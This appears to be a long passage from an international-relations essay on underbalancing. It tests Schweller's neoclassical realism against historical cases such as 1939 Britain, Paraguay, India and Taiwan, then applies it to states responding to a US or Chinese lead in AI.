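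Public support also made the negotiations harder. The Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, read the British press closely and believed it would force Chamberlain to give way. Hucker argues that this confidence led Moscow to raise its demands, and that British and French opinion then began to turn against the Soviets in June. Carley denies that the demands kept rising. Litvinov had raised the security of the Baltic frontier with France as early as 1934, so Moscow was returning to an old concern.

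The historian P.M.H. Bell thinks the talks were bound to fail because the Soviets wanted a sphere of influence in Eastern Europe, which Britain would not grant. If so, ideology had little effect on the outcome. But Britain did concede a good deal. Besides accepting the three-power treaty, it agreed in June to name the countries the treaty would protect, and later to let the political and military agreements take effect together. Each concession came only after weeks of argument, and by August Germany was offering Stalin territory that Britain and France could not.

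## Does internal division explain more than the distribution of power?

Some of the most unified states of the last two centuries attacked stronger coalitions and lost disastrously. This is evidence against the claim that internal division makes a state respond weakly to danger, which implies that the most unified states should be the safest. Evidence from larger groups of states is also mixed. It suggests the distribution of power explains fairly well whether great powers arm against their rivals, while domestic politics helps explain why some arm too late, too little or in the wrong way.

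### Paraguay, 1864 to 1870

Schweller's main example of a united state is Paraguay. In 1864 it had perhaps 450,000 people, against nine or ten million in Brazil. Its ruler, Francisco Solano López, had inherited power from his father and faced no organised opposition. The state owned most of the land, and nearly everyone spoke Guaraní. Stangler reports that Schweller credits the country with "extraordinary cohesiveness" and treats it as the single-minded actor that realists assume every state is. Its forces at first outmatched those of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay combined. According to Herrington, Schweller thinks Paraguay could probably have beaten Brazil and then Argentina if its diplomacy, strategy and tactics had been less inept.

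Paraguay's cohesion may partly explain its ineptness. Brazil sent troops into Uruguay in October 1864. López thought Paraguay's security depended on an independent Uruguay, so he attacked Brazil that December. When Argentina refused to let his army cross its territory, he declared war on Argentina as well. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay signed an alliance against him on 1 May 1865. In Stangler's summary, extreme nationalism blinded López to the growing unity of Argentina and Brazil, and nobody in his government could overrule him. Paraguay fought on until Brazilian soldiers killed López in March 1870. Estimates of the share of Paraguayans who died range from less than 20% to more than 60%.

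Herrington finds Schweller's treatment of the war somewhat inverted. Paraguay was trying to win "a place in the sun", not to balance against its giant neighbours, so the better test of the theory is how Brazil and Argentina responded to Paraguay. Paraguay is also the only clear autocracy among Schweller's main cases, and he does not present it as a case of underbalancing. His case studies therefore provide little evidence on whether division hampers autocracies as it hampers parliamentary governments.

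Even the judgment that Brazil and Argentina underbalanced depends on a disputed reading of the war. Abente, in *The War of the Triple Alliance*, describes one interpretation of the war as a struggle of civilisation against Paraguayan barbarism, and another as a struggle of British imperialism, working through the allies, against Latin American nationalism. Abente adds that the underlying conflict was not directly about specific boundaries. If López attacked mainly because Brazil had intervened in Uruguay, Brazil might have kept the peace by staying out. In that case López could have been appeased, and Brazil's mistake would have been provoking him rather than underbalancing.

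### The fascist states

In a later chapter, *Neoclassical realism and state mobilization*, Schweller (2009) turns from states that balance too little to states that expand too little. These states are reluctant to use force or build up their power even when they could gain wealth or security. He argues that few great powers could make a sustained attempt to dominate their region, because few could extract enough resources from their societies. Fascist ideology allowed the leaders of Nazi Germany, and to a lesser extent those of Italy and Japan, to do so.

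Germany's peacetime spending fits this argument, since in 1938–39 Germany devoted more than twice as large a share of its output to defence as Britain did. Italy fits badly. Even at the height of the Second World War, it spent only about a quarter of its output on the war, while democratic Britain spent more than half. Japan's leadership was not very cohesive, and for years its army prepared to fight the Soviet Union while its navy prepared to fight the United States. Fascism seems to have given Germany a head start, because the regime could demand sacrifices before most people saw any need for them. Once Britons saw the need, their government could extract at least as much.

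Evan Resnick also makes a broader objection to Schweller's theory, which is that the most coherent states attacked recklessly while looser democracies balanced well over the long run. Britain and the United States outlasted the fascist powers, and the United States then contained the Soviet Union for four decades.

The long-run record of democracies is less impressive if it includes those not protected by a sea. Germany overran Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France within about ten weeks in 1940. Resnick is right that cohesion does not make a government prudent, though some cohesive governments were also cautious. Tito's, for example, armed against Stalin and did not attack anyone.

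Schweller's theory can accommodate part of this objection. It concerns how much a threatened state can agree to do and how many resources it can extract. López and Hitler extracted a great deal, and their recklessness does not contradict a claim about capacity. But this defense narrows the theory. The people who can block rearmament can often block a foolish war too, so a state that removes them becomes less likely to underbalance and more likely to overbalance or attack. None of the four variables measures whether leaders judge their opponents correctly, or whether anyone around them dares to say they are wrong.

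The political scientist Matthew Rendall traces reckless aggression to competition between states rather than to cohesion. Rendall argues that a state can survive with many different policies, but that it is hard to survive as a great power. Competition therefore favours states with expansionist institutions and ideologies, and those that become great powers behave as if they wanted influence more than security. If so, cohesion may not cause recklessness, because states that rose through conquest may have become both united and expansionist in the process.

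### Eighteen territorial disputes

Abb (2013), in *What Drives Interstate Balancing?*, tested statistically whether domestic politics usually matters more than power, which a handful of famous wars cannot show. The study, first issued as a working paper of the German Institute of Global and Area Studies, covers 18 pairs of states and 688 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

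Abb wanted cases in which the threat was beyond doubt, so he chose pairs of states in which one had formally claimed some or all of the other's territory and the two had fought over it after 1945 in at least one clash that killed a hundred people or more. He then identified the weaker state in each pair for each year, since that state had the most reason to balance. He measured power with a standard index that averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, soldiers and military spending. The power gap is the stronger state's score divided by the weaker state's.

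The study uses three measures of balancing: soldiers as a share of the population, military spending as a share of output, and the combined strength of a state's allies. For each measure, Abb estimated an equation of roughly this form:

balancing next year = *a* × state strength + *b* × power gap + *c* × democracy + controls + a constant for each country.

State strength here means government consumption as a share of output, a proxy for how much of the economy the state can direct. The equation controls for war and for differences between the two states' political systems. Each country has its own constant, so the equation compares a country with itself in other years rather than with its neighbours.

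| Measure of balancing | Stronger state | Larger power gap | More democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers as a share of population | More soldiers | Fewer soldiers | Fewer soldiers |
| Military spending as a share of output | More spending | More spending | No apparent effect |
| Combined strength of allies | Weaker allies | No strong effect | No strong effect |

State strength mattered in all three equations. A wider power gap raised military spending, as realists would expect, but went with fewer soldiers, contrary to realist expectations. Abb suggests that recruiting more soldiers may narrow the gap, though he notes that soldiers make up only one-sixth of the power index and that the same effect does not appear for spending. The abstract of *What drives interstate balancing?* concludes that domestic factors often influence balancing more strongly than power gaps do.

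That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the World Bank's measure of government consumption includes most defence spending. A government that raises its military budget therefore also counts as a stronger state. Abb compares state strength in one year with balancing in the next, but budgets change slowly, so much of the overlap remains. The causation behind the alliance result could also run the other way. Abb infers that weak states look for allies because they cannot raise enough resources at home, but a state with powerful allies may choose to spend less and so count as weaker.

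The measure of alliances also misses informal partnerships, as Abb acknowledges, because it counts only formal treaties. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so decades of American weapons and aid add nothing to its score. The measure does count non-aggression pacts with neighbours, although these pacts do not commit the neighbours to help.

Much of the equations' explanatory power comes from the constants for individual countries, especially in the equation for alliances, so countries differ in lasting ways that the study does not identify. Some of those differences may be the ones Schweller cares about. If a country has had the same hostile factions for forty years, their effect is included in its constant and the study cannot detect it separately.

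The study measures none of Schweller's four variables, so it does not directly test his theory. It also estimates the separate effects of domestic politics and power, whereas neoclassical realists claim that domestic politics changes how a state reacts to power. Testing that claim would require checking whether the same increase in the power gap produces a smaller response in a divided state than in a united one. Abb's findings do support the more modest view that a state's institutions affect how it arms, and they fit Taliaferro's emphasis on extraction better than Schweller's emphasis on disagreement.

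### How often great powers arm

Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, examine two centuries of great-power history and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that critics have misunderstood Waltz's theory. In their reading, it predicts that states will arm when their rivals arm and copy their rivals' successful military practices, but distrust alliances, because a state can fully rely only on itself.

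In a 2018 exchange of letters among Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues, Rosato and Parent report that great powers responded promptly to others' military build-ups and innovations about 80% of the time between 1816 and 1990. They found only six clear examples of external balancing in the same period, five of them in wartime. They conclude that scholars could explain most of the record of great-power balancing without domestic variables.

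Schweller claims that balance-of-power theory is wrong in most cases because states seldom act as coherent units. This only partly conflicts with Parent and Rosato's claim, because they ask whether great powers respond to their rivals' forces, while Schweller asks whether threatened states, including weaker ones such as Argentina, respond adequately to a particular aggressor. The great-power record also has some survivorship bias, since a country that neglects its forces for long enough stops being a great power.

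Their figures imply that the 1930s were less unusual than the literature on appeasement suggests. Britain and France both rearmed against Germany, and their lack of an alliance with the Soviet Union would need no special explanation, because great powers hardly ever form such alliances in peacetime. But the count is strict. It includes only one peacetime case, so it must exclude looser arrangements such as the staff talks that Britain and France began in 1906, which prepared Britain to send an army to France in 1914.

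Britain's response was prompt but still inadequate on land. The general rarity of alliances also does not explain why Britain committed itself to Poland so much faster than to the Soviet Union. On both points, the evidence about ministers' beliefs and fears adds something to an explanation based on the distribution of power.

The 80% figure also doesn't show that domestic division has little effect. Suppose that great powers faced 100 build-ups, responded promptly to 80 of them, and were badly divided in 30 of the 100 cases. If 15 of the 20 failures came from those 30 cases, divided states failed half the time and united states only 7% of the time (5 of 70), so division would make a large difference. If only six of the failures came from divided states, both groups failed 20% of the time, and division would make no difference. To tell which is true, scholars need to know how divided the states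 were in every case, including those in which they armed on time.

Differences in power can also explain some failures to cooperate without reference to domestic politics. Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, argues that neighbours facing the same potential hegemon are less likely to cooperate closely when one of them is much stronger than the other. Byun's evidence comes from France and West Germany between 1945 and 1965, but the argument also fits Poland in 1939 well. The Soviet Union was so much stronger that Polish leaders had reason to fear its troops even as allies. The argument explains Chamberlain's reluctance less well, because Soviet troops would not have crossed British territory.

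### Is neoclassical realism coherent?

Narizny (2017) argues in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* that, whatever the evidence about particular cases, scholars should abandon neoclassical realism because it is incoherent, unnecessary and prone to methodological errors.

The charge of incoherence starts from the point that realists can infer behaviour from the distribution of power only if they assume that all states want security above all else. Neoclassical realists, like other realists, give priority to international pressure, but they also allow leaders and domestic groups to want other things. Once states differ in what they want, realists can no longer infer from the distribution of power how a given state should behave. Neoclassical realists therefore need a rule for when domestic aims may override international pressure, and Narizny regards the rules they have proposed as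 arbitrary.

Narizny considers neoclassical realism unnecessary because the liberalism of the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik already provides an alternative. Liberalism in this sense starts with what the groups that control a state want and then adds the constraints that other states impose, whereas neoclassical realism starts with international pressure. The term does not imply support for liberal governments.

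Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman defended neoclassical realism in the 2018 exchange, arguing that states put survival first because every other aim depends on it, but may differ in their other aims. Leaders in immediate danger of losing power may temporarily sacrifice some security to save themselves, if they think the damage will be small. They also point out that governments as different as those of Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined the American "war on terror" after the attacks of September 2001, which suggests that international pressure can outweigh domestic differences.

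Narizny replies that the United States had to press different countries in different ways, from persuading Australia to giving Pakistan enormous amounts of aid, and that those countries' domestic preferences explain the difference. He also asks what "immediate" means. A British government can fall at any time, and an American president faces congressional elections every two years, so the political danger could be two weeks or two years away. When the East Fulham by-election frightened Baldwin in October 1933, the next general election was two years away. Without a rule for what counts as immediate, a scholar can classify Baldwin's fear whichever way fits the theory.

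In another of the letters, Davide Fiammenghi denies that Waltz required states to have identical preferences. He reads Waltz's term "like units" to mean only that all states perform the same functions, such as maintaining armies, police forces and schools. Waltz also wrote about isolationist and revisionist states. Narizny answers that isolationism and revisionism are strategies for reaching a goal, not goals in themselves.

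Brian Rathbun had already defended neoclassical realism in 2008 with an argument that fits underbalancing particularly well. For structural realists, the international system constrains states but does not determine what they do. A state's position implies an ideal policy, and when the state departs from that policy, domestic politics and ideas are usually the reason. On this view, neoclassical realism explains why states make mistakes, rather than adding domestic causes merely to account for what power leaves unexplained.

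Rathbun's defence works only if scholars can identify the ideal policy without looking at what happened afterwards, so a benchmark built from advice given at the time is important. Narizny's criticism is hard to answer without such a benchmark, but with one, Schweller's theory can withstand most of it, because the theory specifies particular obstacles in advance and predicts the direction of each one's effect.

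The two approaches also judge the same facts differently. In 1937, businessmen and Conservative MPs forced Chamberlain to replace his proposed tax on the growth of profits. A liberal in Moravcsik's sense would say the government served the interests of the coalition it represented, while Schweller would say domestic resistance kept the country from meeting a threat. They could agree about the cause but disagree about whether the result was a failure, because liberalism itself sets no standard of national security. The definition of underbalancing provides one, and a scholar can use that definition without accepting the rest of realism.

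Nexon draws a similar conclusion about the wider field in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*. Nexon thinks only a weak version of balance-of-power theory may be worth saving, and that scholars should study balancing in its own right instead of leaving it to realists. The argument over labels has continued. In *Forum*, Meibauer and colleagues (2021) respond to complaints that neoclassical realism lacks structure and ignores the boundaries between theories. They maintain that it still holds considerable promise for studying foreign policy.

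### India and Taiwan

India's response to China is a useful recent test because for a decade India had a secure government and a growing rival on its border. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. *Is India underbalancing China?* (2025), in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, concludes that India was underbalancing before 2020 and probably still is. It assesses whether India spends enough on defence, whether it directs the money at the right threats, how efficiently it turns money into military strength, and how willing and able it is to find partners.

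Government vulnerability cannot easily explain this. From 2014 to 2024 the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party had a majority of its own in the lower house, so no coalition partner could have brought the government down over defence. Efficiency looks more important. Pay and pensions take around half of the defence budget, and India must also guard its border with Pakistan, so a rise in total spending may do little against China. That would be a failure to raise and allocate resources more than a failure to agree about the threat.

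Paul (2024), in *The Sino-Indian Rivalry and Balance of Power Theory*, attributes India's behaviour to how serious the danger seemed. Paul argues that states that do not fear for their existence have less need for intense hard balancing (the use of arms and formal alliances). India did more hard balancing from 2017, as China increased its military activity along the border under Xi Jinping. The same party governed India before and after this change, which supports Paul's emphasis on the threat.

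If Paul is right that India did less because it faced less danger, however, India may have done enough, in which case it did not underbalance. The two articles can both be right only if the threat required a larger effort but did not alarm India enough to produce one. To establish that, researchers would need to compare India's forces with what its planners said they needed to hold the border.

Power also seems to explain why India has kept its American partnership. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks describes how the United States imposed extra tariffs on India for buying Russian oil, and how India then cut those purchases to their lowest level in 44 months by January 2026. The government faced much criticism at home for being too timid towards Washington, but it still avoided a quarrel because, the commentary argues, it had no choice but to balance China. A structural realist would expect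 the government to accept this criticism to preserve the partnership.

Taiwan fits Schweller's theory better. It faces a much more serious threat than India, yet by 2015 it was spending about 2% of its output on defence, roughly half the share of twenty years earlier. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* (Templeman, Uzonyi and Flores, 2015) examines why Taiwan's spending fell while China's rose. Reliance on American protection could plausibly explain the fall without any internal division. But since 2024 the president's party has lacked a majority in the legislature, where the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, can together block a budget.

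The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan's Political Polarization Is Playing Into China's Hands* describes the resulting stand-off over a special defence budget meant partly to expand production of missiles and drones. Most of the opposition preferred to pay for an $11 billion package of American arms announced in 2025 and postpone the rest. Opponents of the larger budget feared that it would provoke China just as American help was becoming less reliable. The parties disagreed about the remedy, and those who preferred the smaller programme had the votes to insist on it. A president with a legislative majority could probably have passed the larger one. India's government had such a majority for ten years, and its effort still fell short.

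## What it would mean to underbalance against an AI leader

States can fall behind in artificial intelligence just as they can in aircraft or army divisions. An AI leader is a state whose government or firms hold a substantial lead in the most capable AI systems. Other states underbalance against it only if it is dangerous and cannot be appeased, their own effort is essential, and they still do too little. Whether these conditions hold depends on who leads. A rival such as China might pull ahead of the democracies, or the United States might lead while its democratic allies decide how to respond.

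### Who leads in late 2026

The United States currently leads in AI. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and have about seven times as much computing power, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the computing power advantage at nine to one.

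Comparisons of the models themselves differ more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. Both findings can be right, because a 2.7% lead in performance can take months to close if scores rise slowly.

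An average can also hide wide gaps in particular skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the best American models at hacking. On 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses, the American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would get less from them.

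New American restrictions may widen the lead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a US licensing rule, in force since 19 November, meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. American firms have also become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. This is partly why the Chinese company Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months, which is no worse than the upper end of Wang's estimate of the current lag.

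Europe is much further behind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only two jurisdictions that develop frontier models, and the European Union is not one of them. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that in 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing power, China 14% and the EU less than 5%. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single American site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

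### If China pulled ahead

China looks unlikely to take the lead soon. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, point out that China's top developers still rely mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. But *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, explains that the size of the largest single project matters more than the national total. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put 10% of the world's total into one national project, that project would match or exceed OpenAI's share. Parrack also warns that China could close much of the gap with America overnight by stealing models or research secrets.

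The danger of a Chinese lead depends on what China could do with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by using AI to find every enemy submarine and mobile launcher. A lead in office software would give China neither advantage, although the AI models behind that software might later help it design weapons.

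An AI lead would also leave China's aims uncertain. In one of two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic imagines that China catches up with or overtakes the United States, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models automate repression on a large scale. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in policies that hold them back. Repression inside China, however terrible, would not by itself make China an aggressor against other states.

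The commitment problem Savic and Shirkey describe is a better reason to doubt that concessions would work, because China's present leaders could not bind their successors. Inspection could help less than it did with missiles in 1987, because it is harder to check what a model in a data centre is doing than to count missiles.

The lead could also grow too quickly for governments to respond. Suppose China is eight months ahead. If the useful output of its AI systems doubles every eight months, a laggard on the same path has half as much. If AI speeds up AI research and output doubles every two months, the laggard has only a sixteenth. Britain and France were not ready for war in 1939, even though they had had more than six years to prepare since Hitler took power.

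American effort would be essential against a hostile Chinese leader. Most other democracies could not affect the outcome alone but could contribute to a coalition. A few control something the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands has little computing power of its own, but it could underbalance by letting ASML sell freely to a hostile leader.

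### If the United States leads

The United States is committed to defending many of the countries that now lag behind it in AI, but they may still worry about what it could do with much stronger AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them. American companies, not the government, now have the most capable systems, but the government could buy strategic capabilities from them or become more involved in running them. A future administration might use the same capabilities against allies.

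For now, allies have more reason to worry about dependence, meaning reliance on foreign AI that they could not readily replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that no country can stockpile AI capabilities. Suppliers could raise prices, divert scarce computing power to other customers or cut off access during a crisis. Data centres on an ally's own soil help somewhat, because the host can tax and regulate them, but the models in them fall behind without updates from the provider. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) similarly expects strategic interest to affect who gets access, perhaps through alliance-based spheres of influence.

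These are good reasons for an ally to want AI of its own, but they don't make the United States an aggressor. Allies can also tolerate many of its likely demands, such as that they buy American chips, keep those chips from China and regulate American firms lightly. An ally that accepts such terms and builds little AI of its own has become dependent, perhaps unwisely, but it has not underbalanced.

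Schweller's exception for a world dominated by one very strong state also suggests that American allies are not underbalancing, since they have little hope of matching the United States and benefit from its protection. But Herrington's objection to that exception applies here too, because allies that can still build some capacity today may later find that the gap has become too wide. If the United States then used access to AI to take an ally's territory or control its government, and each concession led to another demand, the ally's earlier inaction would look much more like underbalancing. Whether it was underbalancing would depend on how likely this had seemed when the ally chose to rely on the United States.

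The same ally must also consider China, and its weak effort can mean something different in that case. If American computing power is enough to stay ahead of China, leaving the work to the United States is safe buck-passing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States cannot stay ahead alone. They cite a projection that AI data centres worldwide will need more than 100 gigawatts of power by 2030, while the American grid added only about 50 gigawatts of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023. If they are right, an ally that builds nothing could be underbalancing against China while being merely dependent on the United States. But with three-quarters of the world's most advanced computing power already on American soil, there is still little evidence that any particular ally is indispensable.

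### What balancing could consist of

| Measure | Type | Against a Chinese lead | Under an American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own computing power and models | Internal | Narrows the gap | Reduces dependence |
| Adoption by government and armed forces | Internal | Turns available models into state power | Can deepen dependence if the models are American |
| Pooled projects | External | Combine allies' chips, money and electricity | Give allies more bargaining power |
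| Export controls | Internal if one state acts alone, external if allies coordinate | Slow the leader down | Give leverage to allies with essential suppliers |
| Access agreements | External | Let allies use American models | Make a cut-off less likely |
| Negotiated limits | Neither, if agreed with the leader | Reduce the danger without matching the leader | Restrict how the leader uses its advantage |

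Acquiring computing power is more practical for most governments than building a frontier model, because they can buy chips faster than they can train researchers. Even a small share of the world's computing power can be useful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare holding such a share to being an oil exporter, which can do damage by withholding a few percent of world supply. Members of their proposed coalition of democracies would approve one another's investments faster, secure critical minerals together and do joint research on safety. The British and American test of Kimi K3 is a modest example of external balancing, since it gave the two governments a shared estimate of a Chinese model's abilities.

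An access agreement with the United States counts as external balancing against China, but in relation to the United States it is closer to bandwagoning. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants Washington to export computing power to other countries but not to China. The more this policy succeeds, the more capable America's partners become and the more they depend on the United States.

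A state can negotiate limits with a rival instead of balancing against it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each country would independently verify the other's compliance. Smaller states would have less say, but *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable ones could mediate between great powers and certify what each power is doing when neither trusts the other's claims.

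### What states would do

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resist an AI leader forcefully. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A lagging superpower would first spy on the leader's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every superpower expects this, none will attempt a monopoly. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

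In this argument, threats lead directly to responses, much like the transmission belt that Rose rejected. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss domestic politics, but mainly as something governments should stabilise by improving their decisions and softening the effects of automation. To sabotage a nuclear-armed state's most valuable project, leaders would have to agree that the project was intolerable and that stopping it was worth the risk of war. British ministers took almost five years to agree to send an army to the Continent against a country without nuclear weapons.

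China's response to the American lead so far looks more like ordinary internal balancing. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014 and announced up to $47.5 billion more in 2024. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns Washington not to celebrate too early, because Beijing is preparing for a long contest. But a lead of six to nine months may be too small to test the prediction about sabotage.

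Research from RAND, an American policy institute, pays more attention to how officials decide. It focuses mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants face a sudden AI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. Such exercises could show whether officials agree about a threat and its remedy, which is close to Schweller's elite consensus. They show less about government vulnerability, because the participants don't have to win an election.

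European leaders have not yet agreed how seriously to take the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommends a special report on preparedness, ideally within six months, to be presented to the heads of government in the European Council. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that co-wrote the study, wants the report to carry the political authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The Centre thinks AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. In Schweller's terms, the proposal is an attempt to create elite consensus before a crisis.

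*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests why consensus may be difficult. People who expect the leader to gain lasting dominance want to win the race, while those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence want the race stopped. Others think AI will mostly replace human labour and see the race as ordinary economic competition. A cabinet containing all three views could agree that a rival was ahead and still reject every remedy its members proposed.

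Wang considers domestic politics more directly, arguing that Americans must settle their fears about AI if they want to pull further ahead. So do Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who examine permits, electricity grids and public opposition to data centres. *AI Sovereignty* and *Brokerage in the Black Box* focus on resources and on states' positions between great powers, so they are more useful for working out what a middle power could do than for predicting whether its government would do it.

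### The danger of doing too much

Because the United States already leads China, it may be more likely to overbalance than to underbalance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Washington provoked Beijing into racing, it could lose the race, start a conflict that turned nuclear, or help create an AI that nobody controls. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are far from doves, also oppose a secretive American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They expect China to see such a programme as a bid for monopoly and respond with sabotage or worse.

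The last of these risks adds a term to the earlier formula for when arming is worthwhile. For AI, a government should also count *r* × *D* as a cost, where *r* is the extra chance that its own faster work causes a loss of control and *D* is the damage if that happens:

*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k* + *r* × *D*.

In the earlier example, the chance of danger (*p*) was one in four and the preventable loss (*L*) was 100, so the left side was 25. The right side, the losses from arming and provocation, was 17.5. Now suppose a loss of control would cause losses of 1,000 and racing makes it one percentage point more likely. This adds 10 to the right side, which now exceeds the left at 27.5, so the government should hold back. The extra danger exists even if the rival is hostile, since a catastrophe would harm both countries.

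The disagreement over doctrines matters so much because the answer depends heavily on how bad a rival's lead would be. A government that thinks permanent Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control of AI would also set *L* at 1,000, which would raise the left side to 250. But *r* varies with the form of balancing. Protecting laboratories from theft or helping an ally run existing models adds little to *r*, while racing to build a more capable system may add a lot.

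After accidents and forced pauses that had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow its frontier research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may allow research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so the last chips added to a research project contribute relatively little. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

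Parrack also considers that this could go wrong if China pools its computing power while American firms keep theirs separate, or if export controls fail. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that Washington should seriously seek Chinese restraint in return. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could trust the other without verification. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), they use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The two views are compatible if each government fears losing control enough to want limits, but will accept them only once it can check that the other is complying.

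### How recoverable a lag is

A state that falls behind in AI may be able to catch up by copying. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that since January 2026 the best of these models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. If this gap stays small, a government that waits can recover from its mistake far more easily than interwar governments could. France, for example, had no comparably quick way to acquire an air force in 1938. An adequate response to an AI leader may also cost much less than matching the leader's research.

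Waiting still has limits as a strategy. Running a downloaded model on a large scale takes chips and electricity, and Europe has little of the necessary computing power. Average lags are also a poor guide to military skills, as Kimi K3's hacking results show. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so they give American allies some protection against an American cut-off but much less against a Chinese lead. If the Chinese government believed its firms had moved ahead, it could tell them to stop publishing their models. States that had planned to copy the leader would then need their own computing power and researchers immediately, and a large data centre takes two years on average to build even in the United States.

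## Which domestic conditions would slow democracies facing an AI leader

No democracy has yet faced a hostile AI leader, so nobody can say whether the United States, Britain or France would respond in time, but their politics in 2025 and 2026 show which of the obstacles from the 1930s already exist. Researchers can rate these conditions before they know the outcome, an advantage that most historical cases lack. The table rates the three countries at the end of 2026.

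| Condition | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Growing on chip exports; low on regulation and on how fast to build | Untested on a hostile AI leader | Untested on a hostile AI leader |
| Elite cohesion | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Government vulnerability | Low for the president, who faces an opposition Congress from January 2027 | Low for the governing party, higher for its leader | High |
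| Main resistance in society | To data centres | To benefit cuts | To later retirement and budget cuts |

### Agreement about the danger

Leaders disagree about how powerful AI will become and whether the greater danger is a rival state or losing control of the technology. The American vice president, JD Vance, has said that AI will never replace human beings. He believes that excessive regulation could give China the advantage, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction, according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026).

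Ministers can disagree in good faith about how far AI will speed up its own development, even without a party quarrel, because expert advice does not settle the question. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute advised that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain".

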